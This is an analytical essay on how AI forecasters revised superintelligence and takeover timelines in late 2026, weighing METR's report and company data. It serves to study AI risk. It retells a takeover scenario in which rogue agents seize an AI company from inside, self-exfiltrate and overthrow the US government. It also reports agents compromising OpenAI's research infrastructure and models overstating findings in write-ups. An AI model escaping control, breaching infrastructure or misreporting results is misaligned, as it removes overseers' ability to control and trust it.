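| Superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them significantly | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | None stated | A high risk |
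| Things end disastrously | None stated | Developers press ahead as fast as they can | 50% |

#### The capability and the takeover

The one-in-three chance is that AI systems much better than humans at almost everything will exist. Christiano says people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them, and Patel, introducing the interview, calls this superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. The 10% is the chance that AI takes over or disempowers humanity. A company could build such a system within the year without a takeover, because it could keep control of the system or the system could have no goal of taking over.

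Neither number is a prediction that the event will happen within a year. Christiano's figures imply about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence does not arrive by November 2027, even if nobody slows down. The phrase "we could be 12 months away" in the interview's title is a fair summary only if "could" is read literally.

If "significantly more than 10%" means 20%, and a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then Christiano's estimates imply about a 60% chance (20% divided by 33%) that superintelligence, once built at full speed, would lead to a takeover within the remaining months. That is high, but it fits his view, reported in the interview's introduction, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The lower overall figure of 10% would make sense if he sees a reasonable chance that developers slow down.

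By the same reasoning, the 50% cannot be a one-year figure, because it is larger than the chance of superintelligence within a year. It fits the three-year period of the lectures much better. If the chance of superintelligence were one in three each year until it arrived, the cumulative chance would reach about 70% after three years, and a 50% chance of disaster would be possible. The constant rate is an assumption for illustration. Christiano could equally think the danger will peak in 2027 and then fall if the feedback loop turns out to be weak.

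#### How bullish the forecast is

The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Christiano's one in three is for an event that is harder to reach, a system much better than humans at almost everything, and covers a slightly shorter period. Such a system would presumably also count as a TED-AI, so his chance of a TED-AI by the end of 2027 should be at least one in three, and probably somewhat higher. That puts him at or above the lower end of the project's range. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows down.

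The mathematician Häggström (2026) retells Christiano's scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In it, a swarm of rogue agents gains effective control of an AI company from inside and copies itself out of it. Billions of copies of superhumanly capable AI then take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström notes that Christiano called the timing highly uncertain.

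#### What changed, and why

Christiano describes his earlier position only in general terms. He says the risk used to be hypothetical and lay "at some point in the future", and is now severe over the next 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks that, except for the timing, the world Christiano outlines is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have outlined in 2016. The new evidence is therefore Christiano's judgement that AI could begin to escape human control so soon, rather than his account of how it could happen.

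Constantin reports that Christiano based that judgement partly on hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and partly on METR's findings about Anthropic. In the interview, he said his main short-term worry was that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour going into it. METR's report is the most direct public evidence that this is happening, so it probably mattered more to him than to Patel, though he did not say how much it influenced him.

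Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board could give him information that other forecasters lack, but he had joined only recently, and the reasons he gave were public. His estimate is probably an expert's reading of evidence everyone had, though private knowledge may also have affected it.

Christiano also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. Better security would take at least some months and perhaps 6 to 12, about as long as he thinks superintelligence might take to arrive. He acknowledged that few people share his view that the work should stop now.

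### Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026

Unlike Patel and Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had given a numerical forecast for the speed-up that METR later estimated. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

That forecast fitted what he had seen up to then. In his August 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he looked back at a case he had made for very fast progress that year, which might have produced models that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time by then. Instead, METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Companies had scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several much larger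 training runs without a very large jump.

In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists under his name, he said that a true 4x uplift from Claude Mythos Preview would "radically shorten" his timelines. He estimated the uplift at about 1.6x.

In his growth formula, that estimate gives a pace in the middle of the range he expected for 2026. The full range corresponds to an uplift of about 1.4x to 2x, whereas METR's central judgement requires about 4.2x.

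If METR is right about both the pace and AI's share, Anthropic's researchers had by October reached the level that Greenblatt said in April would radically shorten his timelines. METR's estimate is not quite the evidence he had asked for, which was a careful staff survey. Any figure derived from METR's guess also depends on the weights in Greenblatt's formula. With a labour weight of 0.7 instead of 0.55, the required uplift falls to about 3.1x.

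In his response to METR, he wrote on X that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches the present level of speed-up around March 2027, a comparison that other forecasters picked up. The AI Futures Project's later reconstruction gives April. This close agreement is to be expected, since he and the project use similar models and discuss them with each other. The comparison clearly implies faster progress than he had expected, but it does not give his median for a SAR or for superintelligence.

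Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people, and used Greenblatt as an example. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, above the top of Greenblatt's range. The criticism is reasonable, though Anthropic's figure may include gains that did not come from AI assistance.

### Forecasts by METR staff

METR's report gives no date for superintelligence. Two people connected with the organisation went further in their own names.

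Nikola Jurkovic, whom METR lists as an author of its staff's research notes, gave the more definite forecast. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), written on 13 November, says the median for superintelligence is "perhaps" in early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. Jurkovic also thinks AI will probably automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027. Although the title refers to AGI and one year, the forecast is for superintelligence and is at least 13 and a half months away.

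Jurkovic's post relies more on the METR report than Patel's essay or Christiano's interview does. Jurkovic calls the report substantial evidence that superintelligence is now less than two years away, even after allowing for doubts about the report's conclusions and about how fast AI would improve once it could do the research. The post also cites Greenblatt's comparison with *AI 2027* and infers that AI's research abilities are advancing faster than in a scenario that was already extremely bullish.

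Greenblatt matches the present speed-up to March 2027 in the scenario, about nine months before the scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of that year. If the real world also took nine months from November 2026, superintelligence would arrive around August 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take twelve months and arrive around November 2027. Jurkovic's median is a few months later than both dates, so the forecast seems to make some allowance for the comparison being misleading.

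Such a discount is sensible because the comparison covers only one measure. The comparison also relies on METR's guess about AI's share, so it does little to confirm the report.

Jurkovic uses the forecast mainly to argue about what people should do. Jurkovic argues that in a substantial share of futures, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or an aggressive limit on the pace of development within 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that would take longer than that to produce results. Jurkovic would rather have them press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government, and turn to the federal government only if a much more severe incident occurs first. The 6-to-12-month deadline comes from giving priority to the half of the probability that falls before the early-2028 median, where there is least time to act, rather than from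 the median itself. Mowshowitz adds that a plan is also bad if it has no fallback for a 2027 in which nothing decisive happens.

#### Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast

The other is Ajeya Cotra, who published a detailed forecast of a related quantity in January and was already revising it by March. Cotra's naive extrapolation was never a forecast, so there are no old and new dates to compare.

Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon METR had measured by 14 January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the trend might have become steeper, Cotra chose a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

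Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had expected growth from 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year, which is about 2.3 doublings. The increase from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings, so by that estimate one release accounted for more than half of the expected growth. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded in early March that the January forecast was much too conservative.

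Cotra had already shifted towards expecting faster progress eight months before METR's report, on different evidence. In a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk "in the last couple of years" and writes that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

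### Revisions without a date for superintelligence

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden who often writes about AI risk, revised his timelines in a common way, without giving a median or a probability. On 11 November he wrote that he was shortening his timelines again, and that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years". His statement shows the direction of his revision and the reason for it, but nobody could score it as a forecast, because "may well" covers a wide range of probabilities and the event is undefined.

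METR's report prompted Häggström to bring his forecast forward. He concluded from it that AI is much closer to recursive self-improvement than people had believed. He reproduced Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI performs, and called the change over 12 months nothing short of a paradigm shift. Six days later he wrote that Christiano's interview added further fuel to the process.

In his posts, Häggström relies on METR's report, on Cotra's reading of it and on Christiano, who cited it. Treating Häggström, Cotra and Christiano as three separate reasons to expect superintelligence soon would therefore count some of the same evidence three times.

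Mathematics is a partial exception, because Häggström can judge the evidence there himself. In *What a crazy time to be alive*, published in September, Häggström (2026) discussed how to track AI progress now that models had outgrown METR's time-horizon tests, and singled out hacking and mathematics. The result that shocked him most came from percolation theory, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks and a central focus of his own research. Claude had solved what he considered the field's leading open problem for decades by proving that no infinite cluster exists at the critical point on the cubic lattice in any dimension from two up.

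He knew first-hand how hard that problem was, so his reaction is better evidence about AI's mathematical ability than most commentary. It is weaker evidence about when AI will take over AI research, for the same reasons that limit Patel's argument. He reacted two months before METR's report, and was already calling the pace of progress stupendous.

#### Benjamin Todd

Benjamin Todd had also changed his mind earlier. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He revisited that article in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on 24 October, and concluded that he had underestimated the rate of progress. He had expected four sources of improvement to keep working until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power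 when they answer, and better software around them. All four had kept working so far, but his figures for what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

After METR's report, Todd extended the trends in Anthropic's automation data. Mowshowitz quotes him as forecasting that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and "plausibly" be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This is close to a forecast of a SAR, and it covers research at only one company. Todd's 2025 article was about AGI, which is a different event, so the gap between the two dates does not show how much he revised his timeline.

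Anthropic had published the automation data in September, so Todd could have drawn the same lines before METR reported anything. Mowshowitz thinks many of the others who revised their forecasts were likewise catching up with evidence they should already have acted on. The dates partly support him, since Cotra, Todd and Patel had all started to revise their forecasts before 5 November. Jurkovic and Greenblatt fit his description less well, because both relied on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic had given such estimates before, but METR's was the first from outsiders who had seen the company's internal data.

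### The Defense One report

By 19 November the defence press was covering the revisions. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, written for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Nextgov, which covers technology in the US government, also ran the report, with a summary line that describes AI as speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop".

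The headline does not identify who was seriously wrong or what they were wrong about. Such admissions were common in 2026. Cotra made one in March and Todd in October, and Patel's essay describes a view he had recently rejected. The quotation therefore can't count as a revision by any particular forecaster without a statement from the speaker.

The headline's claim about 2027 is easier to assess, because "may" means only that superintelligence is possible next year. The individual forecasts support that claim, but not a stronger one. Patel considers 2027 plausible but expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of it within a year if developers do not slow down. Jurkovic's median is just after the end of 2027, which implies a somewhat below 50% chance that it arrives before then.

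## Evidence from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, public models and experiments

The November forecasts rely mostly on data from Anthropic. If AI assistance can double one company's pace, competitors with similar models should have sped up too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how much of their research work AI does. These show heavy and growing use of AI, but much weaker signs of faster progress.

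### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. Although this date is a target rather than a forecast, it is at least four months later than the AI Futures Project's medians for a SAR, a more demanding milestone.

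Before June, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

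Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent can finish a day's work in minutes or spend all night on a dead end. OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose alongside use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. Tadepalli's objection about Anthropic applies here too, since AI labour and experiment compute increased together.

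One episode suggests that compute was scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so total use hardly changed. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. This fits the view that experiment compute limits how much extra labour can achieve, though the evidence covers only one week at one company.

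OpenAI's agents are useful but too unreliable to work alone. They complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeed 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but fail 75% of the time at complex coding on inference, the process of running a trained model. If failures were independent, agents would complete a project requiring one task of each kind without help only about 20% of the time.

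Over the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, so it doubts that overall progress will speed up in proportion to its usage figures.

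These figures mostly describe effort and activity, not the pace of progress, so they neither confirm nor contradict METR's. The staff survey in OpenAI's November report implies an uplift of about 1.3x over GPT-5.2, which is harder to reconcile with the 12x average in Anthropic's Slack polls. The different baselines explain only part of the gap.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

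About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged there. Both figures could be true of the same company, because Anthropic measures who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counts the changes in which a person played any part. For example, an engineer who tells an agent what to build and corrects it once has contributed to a change that AI wrote.

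Google DeepMind's steady index conflicts more seriously with METR's finding. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Google DeepMind also uses AI for most of its coding but found no comparable change. Anthropic may have better internal models or use them better. METR may also have attributed too much to AI, or Google DeepMind's index may not capture the kinds of progress that have sped up. METR's finding deserves somewhat more weight, despite the redactions, because METR was an outside assessor, whereas Google DeepMind assessed itself.

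Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then seemed to say something different when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November (the News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements can both be true. Suppose a laboratory's research input has to grow 1.6-fold a year to keep progress steady, because ideas are getting harder to find, and its staff and chips supply only 1.3-fold growth. AI then has to supply the remaining 1.23-fold growth. AI would be a major factor in the year's gains, and progress would have slowed without it, but the index would still rise at its old rate. The interview is also more recent than the October report, and things may have changed in between. Still, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured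 index, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to compare with METR's.

### What Google's return to the frontier shows

Tadepalli cites Google's recent success as evidence against a large AI uplift. Six months earlier, Google's best public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and Tadepalli had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because of their better internal models. Then Google released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli also says that Google's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR reported about Anthropic. If AI uplift now largely determined which company leads, one with weaker internal models should not have been able to catch up.

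The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company that makes 1.9 years of progress in a year gains almost eleven months on a rival that keeps to the old pace, yet the public gap narrowed. But METR warned that Anthropic's old pace may have been unusually slow. If Google was already moving 1.5 times as fast as Anthropic used to, Anthropic would gain only about three months a year, and one strong Google release could hide that.

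Google could also have caught up in other ways. It credited Argon's score to compute and investment, and a company that adds enough chips can keep up with one whose researchers get more help from AI. OpenAI had lost time because it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and then worked under tighter restrictions. Tadepalli also accepts that Google is probably still behind on internal models, which matter most for research.

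Google's return is good evidence that the leader's advantage has not yet begun to compound beyond rivals' reach. It is much weaker evidence against a doubled pace at Anthropic, because the doubling may be recent. Kavukcuoglu's remark, published a week after Tadepalli's post, also weakens the premise. If self-improvement was a major factor in Google's recent gains, Google's return partly reflects AI uplift.

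### Public models and the earlier speed-up

Anyone can test public models, so they offer a check that does not depend on what a company chooses to publish. They show an acceleration, but much of it started too early for AI-driven research to be the cause.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

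Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The result held under four ways of choosing which models to include.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI therefore warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

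Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so the timing fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that the same speed-up reached Anthropic late. Anthropic's doubling could also be a second acceleration.

Epoch AI's analysis also does not show whether the pace is still rising, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data available in April almost as well as the two straight lines did. The straight lines imply that the pace increased with reasoning models and then stayed constant. Only the steepening curves resemble the feedback loop in Cotra's extrapolation.

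#### METR's November update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newer results for public models. They added tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

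Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so its continuation is not in itself an acceleration. Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 average about 156 days over METR's baseline period. If the doubling time is now about four months, the figure Newsroom America gives for the original plot, progress has sped up by roughly 1.3x. That is close to METR's 1.4x for all developers and well short of 1.9x.

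The time horizon may understate the change, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 3, with a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, was in the 2-to-30-minute range. If models' horizons have kept doubling at the same rate since passing that range, the models must be gaining ability faster than before.

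The trend itself seems fairly solid. METR's original analysis treats the time people need for each task as known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks. This untested bias would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower.

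The judgement tasks matter more for forecasts of a SAR. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of these evaluations useful. They still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must therefore be lower than METR's standard for evaluations it would use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

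That is a clear improvement in a year on work that no computer can grade, but forecasters can't extrapolate a rate from a change between two verbal ratings. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Ramez Naam's comparison of task horizons

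The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies with those that forecasters infer from ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred task length for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot the two companies' figures by factors of 111 and 114, respectively.

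Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the smaller ratios are based on the same estimates, the benchmark figure for matching models is between six and seven hours.

#### Why the horizons are hard to compare

METR timed people with relevant expertise on a fixed set of tasks for its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Because those tasks are too short for the newest models, forecasters such as Todd estimate these models' horizons from ECI scores. Naam's main target is therefore an extrapolation rather than a direct METR measurement.

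According to its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess the tasks its researchers had given to agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The tasks were not designed as a test, so they include vague requests and work that depends on a large existing codebase.

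The differences bias the comparison in both directions. Internal agents could get help from people, which raises their success rate. But an employee who knows the code might need ten minutes for a job that would take an outsider an hour, so the same agent would get a shorter horizon inside the company than on METR's tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they give agents harder work as the agents improve, which OpenAI says has been happening. The success rate can therefore stay flat despite the improvement.

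Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every four months, internal work would only be delayed, reaching today's benchmark figure in about 20 months. If the internal horizon grows more slowly than that, the delay keeps getting longer. Four months of data from a changing mix of tasks cannot show whether this is happening. Changes in what researchers delegate would affect the growth rate most if tasks became harder in ways that the estimated human time did not capture.

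#### What defenders can reply

In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some of the real tasks were impossible.

The first has support in the statistics of the time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That alone could reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about 14. Fithian's result also supports the first. If it also applies to work inside companies, going from 12 minutes to 30 requires little extra ability, which leaves a factor of about 13 between 30 minutes and six and a half hours. But counting failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap.

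Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, and he criticises it for that. If horizons double every four months, a one-year lead would multiply Anthropic's horizon by eight. That is a large lead to assume, and Anthropic's internal horizon would still be about a quarter of the benchmark figure.

Impossible tasks could matter more than they seem to because Naam uses an 80% success rate. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers requested, agents would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An S-shaped curve like METR's, fitted to 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, gives an 80% horizon of roughly 50 minutes once those tasks are excluded. Naam's figure of 33 would then fall to about 8. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon is probably around two hours even with the impossible tasks included.

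None of these replies removes the gap alone, but several together could remove most of it, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. The evidence for the gap's direction is stronger. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

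Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to converting ECI scores into task lengths than to the AI Futures Project's November update, which relied more on research taste, uplift and the level of automation. It also does not contradict METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, because models could be far less reliable in real work than on benchmarks and still be improving twice as fast as before.

### Experiments on research ability

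Experiments can test AI's research ability more directly than usage data can. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments, reports the result most favourable to early forecasts. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. This setup separates the model's judgement from its programming skill.

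Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

If a company's researchers learned 2.3 times as much per chip from every experiment, this would ease the compute bottleneck much as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute would. In Greenblatt's formula, that alone would raise the overall pace to about 1.3x. The real gain would be smaller if a leading company's own researchers choose better than the recruited experts did, or if eight tasks that fit into an experiment are easier to judge than a whole research programme.

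In two other experiments, AI had to produce a finished result and did badly. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

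Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. Their scores are poor evidence about whether they could have invented it, but their shortfall shows that knowing about the idea was not enough to make it work as well as the humans had. The test is demanding because the human method was a success chosen from many attempts. A human team with the same budget might also fail to match it.

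In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The study came out in July, before Opus 5.5, and two questions are too few to estimate a success rate.

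These findings seem to conflict mostly because the tests measure different abilities. TasteVal tests how well a model chooses the next experiment when somebody else has set the problem and another system runs the code. Epoch AI's test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues also require an AI to find a good idea, pursue it over a long project and judge honestly whether it worked. A SAR would need all of these abilities. The findings still conflict somewhat, because a model with much better taste than human experts should waste fewer experiments when it looks for a new method. Running TasteVal and Epoch AI's task on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from newer models and how much from the tasks.

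#### A randomised test of uplift

METR has also tried to measure uplift without asking people to estimate it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a METR pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

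This speed-up is larger than the 1.3x that OpenAI's survey implies for frontier AI over GPT-5.2, but the pilot used a task with a clear numerical goal, which suits AI. If the same speed-up applied to all of a company's research, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace about 1.25 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. The pilot also measured only the time people spent working, so the calendar time saved could be smaller if agents kept running while their users were away.

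The pilot's 1.8x can't settle the disagreement between the 12x in Anthropic's polls and the far lower figures elsewhere, because everyone in the pilot had an AI model. If Opus 4.6 already made this task twice as fast as working without AI, the total uplift would be 3.6x. A larger trial could test whether researchers get the four- to tenfold uplift that a doubled pace seems to require, if it included a third group without AI and some tasks with no obvious score to improve.

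## Forecasters who moved little, and the case against a large revision

A forecaster could read METR's report and barely change their timeline for one of two opposite reasons. Some had already expected AI to be speeding up its own development, so they learned little from the report. Others expect the biggest changes to take a decade or more, and doubt that a faster pace at one company alters that.

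### Why Mowshowitz hardly moved

On 9 November Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had shifted his views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had made his major revisions earlier. Lifland and colleagues called the size of the AI-driven speed-up "very unexpected", but Mowshowitz thought it had obviously been happening, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

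Mowshowitz's forecast, from a second post on 18 November, is nonetheless early. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at "not so far under 50%" and said that having nothing close to one by the end of 2028 would be "surprising to me but not shocking". If those phrases mean 43% and 20%, his median without a slowdown is around the spring of 2028. Patel, whose views changed far more, allows a couple of years for a similar milestone. The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to how soon a forecaster expects something to happen.

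Mowshowitz accuses the people making large revisions of catching up late. He asks why they needed METR's staff to confirm what the companies were already saying, and what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. He thinks they are probably right to revise now.

The charge is fair to forecasters who gave the companies' statements no weight, but less fair to those who only discounted them. Anthropic had a reason to impress investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its public risk report in August it had put the speed-up at less than double. A forecaster who half believed the company, and then moved when an outside group saw the data, made no obvious error. Mowshowitz also counts METR's own team, which is hard to accuse of not paying attention, among those who were surprised.

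He is nearly as critical of people who now revise too far. Past data are noisy, and a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift a forecast date by a lot. He considers it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he describes a loss of human control that year as realistic but unlikely.

### Why "potential RSI in 2027" is a weaker claim

Mowshowitz titled his first post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is a weaker claim than a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

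The word "potential" makes it a statement about what could happen. Mowshowitz's post does mention full RSI in under a year, but as the result of a naive extrapolation, and his own odds are lower. RSI is also a process that might produce superintelligence later. Mowshowitz says RSI has clearly begun once humans are increasingly out of the loop, each advance speeds up the next, and this looks set to continue through what would once have been many years of progress. A company could reach that point in October 2027 and still be some way from superintelligence at the end of the year.

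Suppose someone gives RSI a 50% chance of beginning in 2027, with every month equally likely, and thinks superintelligence would follow nine months later. Only a start in the first three months leaves enough time, so the chance of superintelligence in 2027 is a quarter of 50%, or 12.5%. If superintelligence would follow after three months instead of nine, the chance is 37.5%.

The gap is smaller in Mowshowitz's own vocabulary, because his "superintelligence" includes a SAR, which is close to what he means by full RSI.

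### What divides Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects rapid progress too, but on a much longer schedule. On 27 November, Patel (2026) published a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

Their main disagreement is about an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. According to Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance of one before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a lower figure over a longer period, 10% to 20% over three years. If the risk is the same every month, that is 7% to 14% by the end of 2028.

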